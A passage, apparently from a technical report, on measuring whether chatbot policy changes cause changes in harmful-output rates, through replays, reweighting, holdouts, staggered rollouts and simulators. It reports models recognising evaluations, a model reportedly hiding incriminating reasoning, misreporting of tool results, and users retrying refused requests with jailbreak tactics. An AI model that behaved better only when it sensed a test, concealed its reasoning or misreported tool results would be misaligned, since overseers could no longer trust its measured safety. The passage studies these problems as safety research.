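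Averaging several runs of each replay reduces this noise. Li and colleagues also reduced it by reusing the model's outputs up to the first reworded message, so that both versions of a day shared the same random events until then. Neither technique reduces the random variation from selecting prefixes, which matters most for the input effect because that effect compares two different samples of conversations.

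### Which traffic the sample represents

A replay measures the policy effect on the conversations in the sample. OpenAI's ChatGPT sample leaves out business, API and temporary chats, chats with attachments, employees' chats, and Codex, the company's coding agent. It covers only the Thinking models, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues say that they excluded chats with attachments because of technical limits in their pipeline, and that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

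The missing traffic could change the conclusion. Suppose it makes up 40% of all turns, and a new policy lowers the harmful-output rate by 5 per 100,000 in the sampled traffic but raises it by 5 per 100,000 in the rest. The overall rate then falls by only 1 per 100,000. The effects could differ this way if the missing traffic is largely agent and document work, where models fail differently than in chat. Where privacy rules allow, an operator can replay the missing segments separately. Otherwise, it should limit its claim to the sampled traffic and state what share of traffic is missing.

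The prefixes must also come from the right period. Williams and colleagues drew theirs from a wide window and later suspected that the most recent weeks would have given better forecasts. But for an attribution, the prefixes must come from the two periods whose rates are being compared, even if more recent ones are available.

In one test, replaying old conversations from a different group of users gave harm rates of roughly the right magnitude for most harms. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in which people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to publication. The replayed rates differed from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT prefixes.

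WildChat also predicted which of two models would have the lower production rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure may understate how useful the replay is for attribution. Every model answered the same WildChat requests, so a difference between two models is a policy effect on those requests, while production rates also reflect changes in what users asked. A replay that ranked GPT-5.2 as safer than GPT-5.1 on sexual content would count as wrong in this test, even if GPT-5.2 was safer on the same requests.

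*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, is less encouraging. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six categories connected with agentic work, such as misreporting tool results, were about 37 times as large as those in other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all misalignment categories, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average, and the size of the difference is uncertain. Larger errors in the agentic categories are to be expected, because WildChat has little agentic work and about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns.

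WildChat prefixes elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to production. The ChatGPT replay of GPT-5.4 used much more recent prefixes, yet it missed 95% of the calculator hacking. The two results concern different models, but they fit the view that the environment, not the prefixes, caused the second replay's failure.

### Whether the model detects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with users. To check whether replays are recognisable as tests, Williams and colleagues had separate instances of GPT-5.2 read whole conversations and classify each as ordinary traffic or an evaluation. These detectors labelled 5.12% of about 224,000 replayed conversations as evaluations, and 5.38% of about 300,000 from production. For conventional safety and capability tests, the rate was between 98.9% and 100%. The false alarms in production came mostly from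 users who were casually testing the chatbot or wanted help with school assignments.

Two further measures use the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. It stated that it was in an alignment evaluation in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.076% of replayed conversations and 0.12% of real ones. By all three measures, the replays looked slightly less like tests than production did. The samples are large, so chance is an unlikely explanation (the gap between 5.12% and 5.38% on the first measure is about four standard errors). The replays therefore didn't match production perfectly, but none of these results suggests that replaying a conversation alerts the model.

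These results come from GPT-5.2 answering its own prefixes. In a forward replay, a model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and the change of style could be a clue that it is being evaluated. A little evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.2's prefixes with GPT-5.4. That replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would mention being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 turns, and the production figure was 2.2. Both figures count only what the model writes in its reasoning.

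Such measures may work less well for newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of the alignment results. If Astra behaved better because it detected the simulation more often than Sol did, part of the improvement would not carry over to real use.

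For attribution, equal detection rates matter more than low ones. If a model treats 5% of conversations as tests both in production and in the replay, the replay reproduces whatever effect this has on the model's answers. If detection is more common in the replay, the replayed harm rates can be biased, and the estimated policy effect is distorted when this difference is larger for one policy than for the other. An operator should therefore run the detector on replayed and real conversations from every model it compares. Comparing the harm rates of flagged and unflagged conversations would show how much a difference in detection could matter.

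### When the old policy can no longer run

A backward replay needs the old policy, but operators retire models and overwrite system prompts. Even a model still available under its old name may have changed, since OpenAI's system cards compare new models with the latest versions of older ones, not the versions users first received. To keep backward replay possible, an operator has to archive the model with its system prompt, filters, tool definitions and sampling settings. It can test the archive by replaying some of the old policy's own prefixes and checking that the harmful-output rate matches the old one.

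If the old policy can't write new replies, reweighting the logged ones may still give an estimate. Suppose a logging policy π_log answered n inputs x_i with replies y_i, and H_i is 1 if the grader labelled reply i harmful and 0 otherwise. The *inverse-propensity estimator* of the rate under a target policy π_target is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ w_i · H_i, where w_i = π_target(y_i | x_i) / π_log(y_i | x_i).

A reply that the target policy would have given twice as often counts double. The estimate is correct on average because the logging policy's probabilities cancel. For a single input x,

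Σ π_log(y | x) · [π_target(y | x) / π_log(y | x)] · H(x, y) = Σ π_target(y | x) · H(x, y),

where the sums run over all possible replies y. Angell and colleagues used the same weights to estimate the difficulty of individual requests.

When an operator estimates the old policy's rate on new inputs, the new policy is the logging policy and the old one is the target. The operator needs the probability that the old model would have written each logged reply. This is feasible as long as the model's weights survive, even if its tools or production environment don't. If the operator has deleted the model, the importance weights w_i are unknown and the method fails as well.

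The estimator also requires *overlap*, which means the logging policy could have produced every harmful reply that the target policy might give. A new filter that always blocks instructions for making weapons violates this condition. The new logs contain no such replies to reweight, so the estimate for the old policy is too low and the filter appears less effective than it was. Sampling settings that rule out unlikely words can also violate the condition, though the effect is harder to notice.

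With long replies the weights become unstable even when overlap holds. A language model writes a reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one), so w_i is a product with one ratio for each token. Suppose the ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, which means that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10%. The average squared weight after T tokens is then 1.01^T, and dividing the number of replies by it gives a rough effective sample size:

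| Tokens per reply | Average squared weight | What 200,000 replies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 74,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 10 |

At 1,000 tokens, nearly all replies have a weight close to zero, and a few with enormous weights determine the result. An effective sample of ten replies can't measure a harm that occurs 20 times in 100,000. The problem is worse for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning adds many more tokens to the product. Capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but too low, because it reduces the weights of replies that were much more typical of the old policy.

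The estimator works much better when the random choice is between policies rather than between words. An operator could keep sending a random 1% of new traffic to the old policy. Each of those turns would get a weight of 100, overlap would be guaranteed, and the operator wouldn't have to compute the probability of any reply. Out of ten million turns, the old policy would answer about 100,000 and, at a rate of 20 per 100,000, produce about 20 harmful replies, enough for a rough estimate. But the operator has to plan this before the release and leave some users with a policy that it may believe is less safe.

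### How well the forecasts did

The forecasts by Williams and colleagues test most of these premises together. A forward replay predicts the production rate only if the inputs, environment and sample are all close enough to reality, and if users' requests don't change much after the release.

Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that simply reuse GPT-5.2's production rates.

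Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. OpenAI's usual alternative to replay is a set of "challenging prompts", production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that both methods cover, 13 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Of the 14 smaller changes, replay got 8 right and the challenging prompts got 9, so neither method did much better than guessing.

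Williams and colleagues had registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. The first was that replay would forecast its rates better than the previous model's rates would, and the second that it would beat forecasts from the challenging prompts. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more, and an audit of production conversations found none. To test the two hypotheses about accuracy, they filed predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. After it, they improved the pipeline and filed new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in both baselines. The p-values refer to an average score across categories, and the counts show in how many of them replay scored better:

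| Predictions | Against the previous rate | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **6 March, before release** | 11 of 20, p = 0.642 | 7 of 9, p = 0.135 |
| **20 April, outcomes unseen** | 12 of 20, p = 0.199 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| **Corrected, outcomes seen** | 11 of 20, p = 0.657 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The final results do not support the claim that replay beats the previous rate. Replay's advantage over challenging prompts is suggestive, but according to the paper, readers should not treat it as confirmed, because the last corrections came after the outcomes were known. The 6 March forecasts, which most resemble real use, established neither advantage.

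Reusing the previous rate scored better than replay in the final comparison, but calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the net margin. Replay came closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less, because the previous rate is a good estimate when little has changed.

The direction test is the most useful of these results for attribution. Both rates in each of those forecasts probably come from the same prefixes, so the predicted change is the effect of the policy change on old inputs. The production rate moved in the predicted direction in 12 of the 13 large changes. The exception was sexual content under GPT-5.2, where harder requests may have outweighed a real improvement in the policy.

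## When users change their requests because of the policy

The harder requests that GPT-5.2 received could come from an exogenous shift, caused by something like the news or the season, or from an induced shift, caused by people reacting to the new model. Both appear in the logs as a change in inputs, but only the induced shift is a consequence of the release.

### Two paths from policy to harm

A policy affects outputs directly by determining how the system answers a given request. It also affects later outputs indirectly, because people who get a different answer behave differently afterwards, which changes the inputs. News, seasons and fashions also change the inputs, but independently of the policy.

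Let D(π, t) be the inputs that users send in month t when policy π is in force. The old inputs are then D(π_old, 1) and the new ones D(π_new, 2). To tell the two shifts apart one needs a third set, D(π_old, 2), which is what users would have sent in the second month if the operator had changed nothing. With it, three effects can be defined for the second month:

- The *total effect* is R(π_new, D(π_new, 2)) − R(π_old, D(π_old, 2)).
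- The *effect at fixed inputs* is R(π_new, D) − R(π_old, D), where both policies answer the same inputs D.
- The *effect through inputs* is R(π_new, D(π_new, 2)) − R(π_new, D(π_old, 2)).

The total effect is the sum of the other two if D is D(π_old, 2). Forward and backward replays estimate only the effect at fixed inputs.

### A filter that works and a rate that rises

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot for something harmful once a month and succeed 10% of the time. A new filter cuts the success rate to 4% per request, but the same people now try three times a month. If attempts are independent, each person's monthly chance of succeeding at least once rises from 10% to 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%.

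| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Success rate per harmful request | 10% | 4% |
| Harmful outputs | 100 | 120 |
| People who succeed at least once | 100 | 115 |
| All requests | 100,000 | 102,000 |
| **Harmful outputs per 100,000 requests** | 100 | 118 |

A replay of the old requests would correctly show the 60% fall in the success rate per harmful request, but it would predict 40 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests, about a third of the actual figure. If each person made two attempts, only 7.8% would succeed, and the filter would still reduce the number of people who do. That reduction disappears at about 2.6 attempts per person.

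The result depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that 8% of people know a trick that gets past the new filter half the time, and the rest never succeed. The success rate per request is still 4%, but after three attempts only 7% of people have succeeded, fewer than under the old filter. People who learn from each refusal would raise that figure, because their third attempt is more likely to succeed than their first. Others may succeed just by sending the same request again.

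### How people react

A chatbot sometimes refuses a request in one conversation and answers a nearly identical one in another, partly by chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation as a natural experiment, with data from two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The study compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the text of the request and a moderation model's rating of its risk. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and traffic sample with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

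Users of Koala-13b, a small open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev compared similar requests, because people who send risky requests tend to stop early whatever the reply. The adjusted estimates would still be wrong if the model reacted to wording that the adjustment missed, such as signs of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), and that wording also predicted whether the user would continue.

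Users who stayed after a refusal mostly kept asking for the same thing. Of the non-empty messages sent straight after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated with jailbreak tactics such as role-play or threats. Only 6.5% of messages after an ordinary answer used such tactics. The jailbreak figure is more informative than the 58%, because users often refine their requests after an ordinary answer too. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check the model often produced what it had just refused.

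These reactions to a single refusal within one conversation don't show whether people come back the next day, or with a new account, once they learn that a product has become stricter. Kireyev also notes that both collections over-represent enthusiasts and testers, who may retry more than most people. Even for one fixed version of GPT-4o, the reaction varied with the users. A refusal led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests.

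Users who leave a service because of a policy also change its rate of harmful outputs. If they were the ones asking for harmful things, the rate falls further than rerunning old requests under the new policy would predict. Some of these users just move to another service. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about refusals in mental-health conversations, said of being refused by ChatGPT, "I opted for Gemini." When X limited Grok's image tool to subscribers, the tool remained available without a login on Grok's own website, according to *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience. One service's rate can therefore fall while the total amount of harm stays much the same.

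A policy also affects who uses the chatbot. A more permissive chatbot attracts people whom its competitors refuse, while an age limit removes all requests from younger users, including harmless ones. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user wrote that an app had helped with their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor." If most requests from minors were harmless, excluding minors would reduce the number of harmful outputs but could still raise the rate.

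Finally, a different reply can change the rest of the conversation. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects conversations together with users' own judgments of them, found an average of 6.1 user turns in failed conversations and 3.1 in successful ones. Difficult tasks may both fail more often and take longer, so poor replies may not explain the whole gap. Still, a policy that frustrates people will probably make some conversations longer and end others early, which changes the mix of turns used to calculate the rate.

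Replaying whole logged conversations doesn't capture how users change their requests in response to a new policy, because the later messages in each log were replies to the old model. tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* describes a team that nearly abandoned a new model because it won only 47% of replay comparisons with the old one. This is a practitioner's blog post without published data.

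### Performative prediction and the Lucas critique

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general form. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and define two kinds of risk:

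PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on D(θ),

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average loss of model θ′ on D(θ).

If the loss is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the *performative risk* is the harmful-output rate in production. The *decoupled performative risk* is the rate in a forward replay, where θ is the old policy and θ′ is the new one.

Their framework assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This rules out exogenous shifts, which attribution has to account for, so D(π, t) above extends the framework by including the month.

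Perdomo and colleagues also give a condition under which the reaction stays small. They call the map from models to data ε-sensitive if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. Suppose also that the probability of harm changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Without exogenous shifts, the error of a forward replay is then

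|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ L · ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

A replay should therefore be more accurate for a small update than for a large one. The bound gives little reassurance in practice, because ε is unknown and L can be very large when a slight rewording turns a refusal into an answer. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the work that followed, classifies problems by how much information is available about the map. Chatbot operators have very little, because they observe the map only for policies they have deployed, and those observations include the effects of whatever else changed at the time.

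Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that historical relationships alone cannot predict what a new economic policy will do, because people formed their habits under the old policy and will change them under the new one. A common illustration is Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold. The absence of robberies there doesn't mean the guards are unnecessary, because the guards deter thieves.

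A replay can also underestimate the effect of an old safety filter. If an operator replays this month's requests with the filter switched off and finds few extra harmful replies, the filter may be unnecessary, or people may have stopped sending the requests it blocks, in which case they would start again once they heard it was gone. A replay is therefore weaker evidence for removing a long-standing safeguard than for adding a new one, because logs from before a safeguard is added still contain the requests it is meant to stop.

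### When replay is accurate anyway

A replay can miss how users react to a policy change, but that reaction may be small. People can't respond to a change before they notice it, and most requests have nothing to do with safety rules. Williams and colleagues' preliminary finding that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement is some evidence against a large reaction within conversations. That evidence depends on how realistic the simulated turns were, and it doesn't cover people who leave, return with a new account or arrive because of a product's reputation.

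The GPT-5.4 results also limit how much the shift in inputs could have mattered. The error from using old prefixes was at most about 2.5×, which includes both the exogenous and the induced shift. However, the two shifts could have partly cancelled, and a factor of 2.5 is large compared with most changes that an attribution has to explain. The measurements also covered only days 7 to 21 after release, so a workaround that took two months to spread would not have affected the result.

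People may hardly react to a safeguard they don't notice. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 members each. In the second, a filter hid offensive posts from half of the members, cutting their views of such posts by 95%. These members visited as often as the others and wrote about as much, including about as much offensive content. Grüning and Katsaros also cite an earlier study of Facebook, in which people became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one of theirs and told them so, while hiding comments had no significant effect. Users can see when a chatbot refuses, so they will probably react more to a refusal than Nextdoor's members did to the filter.

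Users can also react quickly. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts, within 25 minutes. The researchers assigned the generators at random and did not tell participants which one they had. Participants with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those written by participants with the older DALL-E 2, and the gap widened with successive attempts. A bonus for the best results gave participants a reason to keep trying. Someone determined to get past a filter also has a reason to persist, but someone who asks an awkward question out of curiosity may drop it. Whether a replay is still accurate therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as the time since the release.

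### Randomising users

To measure the total effect, an operator has to let people react to each policy during the same period. In a *randomised holdout*, a random share of users keeps the old policy after the release. The estimator is the difference between two production rates:

total effect ≈ (rate among users on the new policy) − (rate among users on the old policy).

If an operator randomly assigns users to the old or new policy, changes in requests that the policy didn't cause affect both groups equally and cancel out in the comparison. The operator has to assign whole users rather than single messages. If it sends a random 1% of *messages* to the old policy, those messages come from people who mostly deal with the new policy and have adapted to it. That experiment is a live version of backward replay, which runs new inputs through the old policy. It measures the policy's effect on fixed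 inputs, so it leaves out the effect of users changing their requests.

The operator can improve the estimate by subtracting each group's rate before the release from its rate afterward, as Grüning and Katsaros did with their averages. In their first trial, the number of offensive comments that a member viewed in 30 days went from 2.25 to 2.35 in the control group and from 2.29 to 2.07 in the group with the filter. The estimated effect is (2.07 − 2.29) − (2.35 − 2.25), or about −0.3 views. Members entered the trial on a day when they visited the site, so activity jumped that day in both groups. Without the control group, the researchers could have mistaken that jump for an effect of the filter.

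The main assumption is that one person's behaviour doesn't depend on which policy other people have. Spillovers between users violate it. If people on a new filter discover a wording that works and post it online, people in the holdout will copy it, which will raise the holdout's rate and make the filter look better than it is. People refused under the new policy may also borrow an account that still has the old one. On Nextdoor, members of both groups read and wrote in the same neighbourhood threads, so a change in one group's tone could have reached the other and hidden part of the effect.

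A holdout also does not measure the policy's effect on who arrives. New users come because of what they have heard about the product as a whole, and random assignment divides them equally between the two policies. The rate per turn also stops including people once they leave, so it helps to report harmful outputs per *assigned* user as well, counting those who left as zeros from then on. Neither figure includes harm that moved to another product.

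No AI company appears to have published the rollout of a safeguard with a randomised holdout or a staggered comparison. Kireyev suggests this is partly because a trial of a refusal policy means deliberately answering risky requests that the company would otherwise refuse, and partly because firms that build on another company's model usually have no control over its refusals. Companies tend to publish other kinds of evidence. For example, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter by the Chinese security firm Sangfor that is retrained on new attacks as they appear in live traffic, and evaluates it on test sets for six new threats. Such tests show that the filter recognises those attacks, but not what the attackers did next.

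### Staggered rollouts

If randomising users is impractical, an operator can release the policy in some countries first and compare the changes. The *difference-in-differences* estimator is

(early countries after − early countries before) − (late countries after − late countries before),

where "after" means the period in which only the early countries have the new policy. The assumption is that, without the release, the rates in both groups would have moved in parallel.

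*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this design to study an AI writing tool, not a safeguard. Change.org gave the tool to users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers estimated an overall effect and a separate effect for each week. Weekly estimates would be especially useful for a safeguard, because a fading effect could mean that people are learning to get around the safeguard. Such a comparison is vulnerable because it relies on a single late country. An election in Australia during those eleven weeks could change what Australians write, and the analysis would count that change as an effect of the tool elsewhere.

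"Parallel" can mean rising by the same amount or by the same percentage, and the two give different estimates when groups start from different levels. Suppose the harmful-output rate rises from 40 to 44 per 100,000 in the early countries and from 10 to 15 in the late ones. If both rates would have risen by the same amount without the policy, the early countries would have reached 45, and the policy lowered their rate by 1. If both would have risen by the same percentage, the early countries would have reached 60, and the policy lowered their rate by 16. Several months of earlier data can show which assumption fits better, but they can't guarantee that it continued to hold.

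When a policy rolls out in many waves, a common regression method uses countries that already have it as controls for those that get it later. If users in the earlier countries are still adapting, the method treats their adaptation as an ordinary trend and subtracts it from the estimated effect in the later ones. Comparing each wave only with countries that don't have the policy yet avoids this.

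A regional rollout captures more of users' reaction to the policy than a holdout does, because the measured effect includes word of mouth and new users within a country. But workarounds published online spread easily across borders, and people can use a VPN to appear to be in another country.

### Interrupted time series

When every user gets the new policy on the same day, the only comparison left is with the past. An *interrupted time series* fits a trend to the weeks before the release and looks for a break:

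R_t = a + b·t + c·P_t + d·P_t·(t − T) + e_t.

R_t is the rate in week t, T is the week of the release, P_t is 0 before it and 1 from then on, and e_t is noise. The coefficient c measures the immediate jump and d the change in slope. This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened in week T.

If users need time to react, c should be close to the effect at fixed inputs, so an operator can check it against a replay. The later change in slope is harder to interpret because it may come from users adapting or from an unrelated change that began after the release, and a single series isn't enough to distinguish the two.

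Attribution typically fails because two changes happen at once, as with OpenAI's model update and routing tests in autumn 2025. Frequent updates make this worse. Sangfor's system closed 14 new threat scenarios in two months, about one every four days, so a weekly series would have more changes than data points.

### Combining a holdout with a replay

A holdout gives the total effect and a replay gives the effect at fixed inputs, so an operator can use both to separate all three parts of a change. The operator keeps a random group of users on the old policy through the second month, records the harmful-output rate in both groups, and replays the holdout group's prefixes with the new policy.

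In the earlier chatbot example, the rate rose from 14.95 to 19.92 per 100,000 despite a better policy, as borderline requests doubled from 1% to 2% of traffic. If a holdout group had stayed on the old policy and borderline requests had risen to only 1.4% of its traffic, its rate would have been 0.986 × 5 + 0.014 × 1,000 = 18.93. The new policy's rate on the holdout's requests would have been 0.986 × 4 + 0.014 × 800 = 15.14.

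| Part of the change | Calculation | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Exogenous shift** | 18.93 − 14.95 | +3.98 |
| **Policy at fixed inputs** | 15.14 − 18.93 | −3.79 |
| **Induced shift** | 19.92 − 15.14 | +4.78 |
| **Observed change** | 19.92 − 14.95 | +4.97 |

The total effect of the policy is −3.79 + 4.78 = +0.99. Users who were refused under the new policy sent so many more borderline requests that the harmful-output rate was higher than it would have been without the release. The four cells alone would have given an input effect of +9.95 under the old policy, but would not have shown that much of it was a reaction to the new policy.

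Replay errors affect only the fixed-input and induced parts of this table. If the replay makes the new policy's rate 2 per 100,000 too low, the fixed-input part is 2 too low and the induced part is 2 too high. The exogenous shift and the total effect remain correct because both are calculated from production rates alone. An operator that trusts its holdout but not its replay can therefore still tell whether the release lowered the harmful-output rate.

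The experiment by Jahani and colleagues is the closest published example of this combination, though it measured how closely the images matched the target and not how harmful they were. They replayed prompts from the DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 groups on both models. Since both groups took part at the same time and chance decided who was in which, the difference between their prompts is an induced shift with no exogenous part. The gains in similarity over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts were:

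| | Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | Prompts by DALL-E 3 users |
|---|---|---|
| **Run on DALL-E 2** | 0 | +0.0020 |
| **Run on DALL-E 3** | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

They conclude that about half of the improvement came from the better model and half from users adapting their prompts, but this split assumes that the model changes first. If the prompts change first, adaptation accounts for only 0.0020, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the model for the remaining 0.0144, because the longer prompts helped only with the better model. The order could matter as much for a safeguard, since a workaround for a new filter may achieve nothing against the old one. An operator with a holdout can check this by also replaying the new group's prefixes with the old policy.

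## Simulation models fitted to logs

Replaying a single reply ends when the model has answered. Many harms come later, after the model has called a tool or the user has written back, and by then the log may hold the wrong continuation. Suppose the old model listed the files in a folder and the new model deletes the folder. The logged list of files is not a possible result of the new command. The same problem arises when files or web pages have changed since the original session, and when users would have reacted differently to the new reply. An operator can then replace the missing part of the world with a simulator:

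| Simulator | What the analyst fits, and to which data | Counterfactual it produces |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | A language model's prompts and reference material, from logged tool calls and saved code | How a session would have gone if another model had taken the next steps |
| **Users** | A model trained on real users' messages, or a prompt containing a goal from a logged conversation | How a conversation would have continued if another policy had been answering |
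| **Population** | The number of people who try something harmful, how often they try and how often they succeed, from logs, surveys or tests | How many harmful outputs there would have been with another policy or other numbers of attempts |

### OpenAI's tool simulator

Many of a coding agent's tool results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the state of a server, and rebuilding all of them is often impractical. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems to measure how often it causes harm would be dangerous, because it could leak data or break something.

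When they replayed the roughly 120,000 employee coding sessions described earlier, Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 write the results that the tools would have returned. They gave this simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model makes a call that is already in the log, the simulator can return the logged result, and for a similar call it can adapt one. This also reproduces temporary failures, such as a lost connection.
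- **The code as it stood at the time**, in an isolated container. The simulator can run any command there that doesn't need a network or other outside state, and return the real result.
- **A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions**, which provides examples of what a given tool normally returns.
- **Read-only access to network services**, so that it can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

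To measure realism, the researchers showed a second model, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a session with its real ending and a simulated one in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested improved the result by itself, and the gains accumulated when aids were combined. They also had agents rewrite the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the second model better at detecting simulated endings.

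### Why passing as real is not enough

A discriminator test can miss large errors in a simulated harm rate because it mostly measures whether typical sessions look real, and harms are very rare. Suppose a harm occurs in 20 of every 100,000 real sessions, and a simulator reproduces everything perfectly except that this harm never happens. Even a perfect discriminator could tell real from simulated only in those 20 sessions and would have to guess in the rest. Shown a real and a simulated ending to a session, it would mistake the simulated one for the real one 49.99% of the time, which is 0.01 percentage points below chance. It would take about 25 million comparisons for that gap to equal one standard error.

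In the OpenAI test, GPT-5.4 produced the real endings and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned in most categories, but the discriminator did no better than chance. A score near 50% can therefore occur even when the two sets of sessions differ in misbehaviour, and it may also mean that the discriminator is weak.

Same-model replay tests whether simulation reproduces production misalignment rates. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, its misalignment rates were "just about" within the error bars of the production rates. This is better evidence for attribution than the 49.5% figure, because attribution relies on these rates. For rare categories, though, the error bars are so wide that a simulated rate could be far off and still fall within them.

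The simulator's task is also easiest when a model continues its own session, because the model will often repeat the logged calls and the simulator can copy the logged results. A different model is more likely to make different calls, and Williams and colleagues note that the original session is less useful when it does. This could bias a comparison between policies, because they also say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. If the simulator copies those failures for the old model but generates successful results when the new model makes different calls, the new model will have fewer occasions to misbehave and will look safer than it is.

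An operator can check for this bias by repeating the same-model replay with the rest of the original session hidden from the simulator. If the harm rates stay close to production rates, the simulator can probably handle a model that departs from the original session. The operator can also compare forecasts with production rates after the release. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no production rates to compare them with.

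### Simulated users

A user simulator is usually a language model that writes the next message in place of a person. Some developers train one on real users' messages, while others prompt an ordinary model with a goal taken from a logged conversation. Either kind can continue a conversation after a reply that no real user has read, so in principle it could show whether people would give up, rephrase or escalate under a new policy.

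Real users behave quite differently from current simulators. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. They gave each simulator real users' goals to pursue with a new assistant. A language model then described how each real and simulated user had behaved, including how they made requests and responded to the assistant. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how much the distribution across clusters differed between real and simulated users, on a scale where 0 means the distributions are identical.

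When real users were compared with other real users who had similar goals, they scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, where lower scores mean a closer match. The best simulators scored 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing. The best writing simulator, UserLM-8b, had trained on WildChat itself, and the next best scored 0.466. A simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the simulators closest to real users, produced too few curt, businesslike messages and too many greetings and thanks.

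Part of this gap may be due to the difference in assistants. The real users had talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5, a much newer model. People probably complain and correct less when the answers are better, so even a perfect simulator might have scored above the real users' 0.028. The comparison between real users doesn't have this problem, because both sides come from WildChat.

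In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this by testing the same agent with both people and simulators. They recruited 451 people to play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people but as little as 22.2% of the time with simulators, so testing with a simulator could miss more than a third of the failures.

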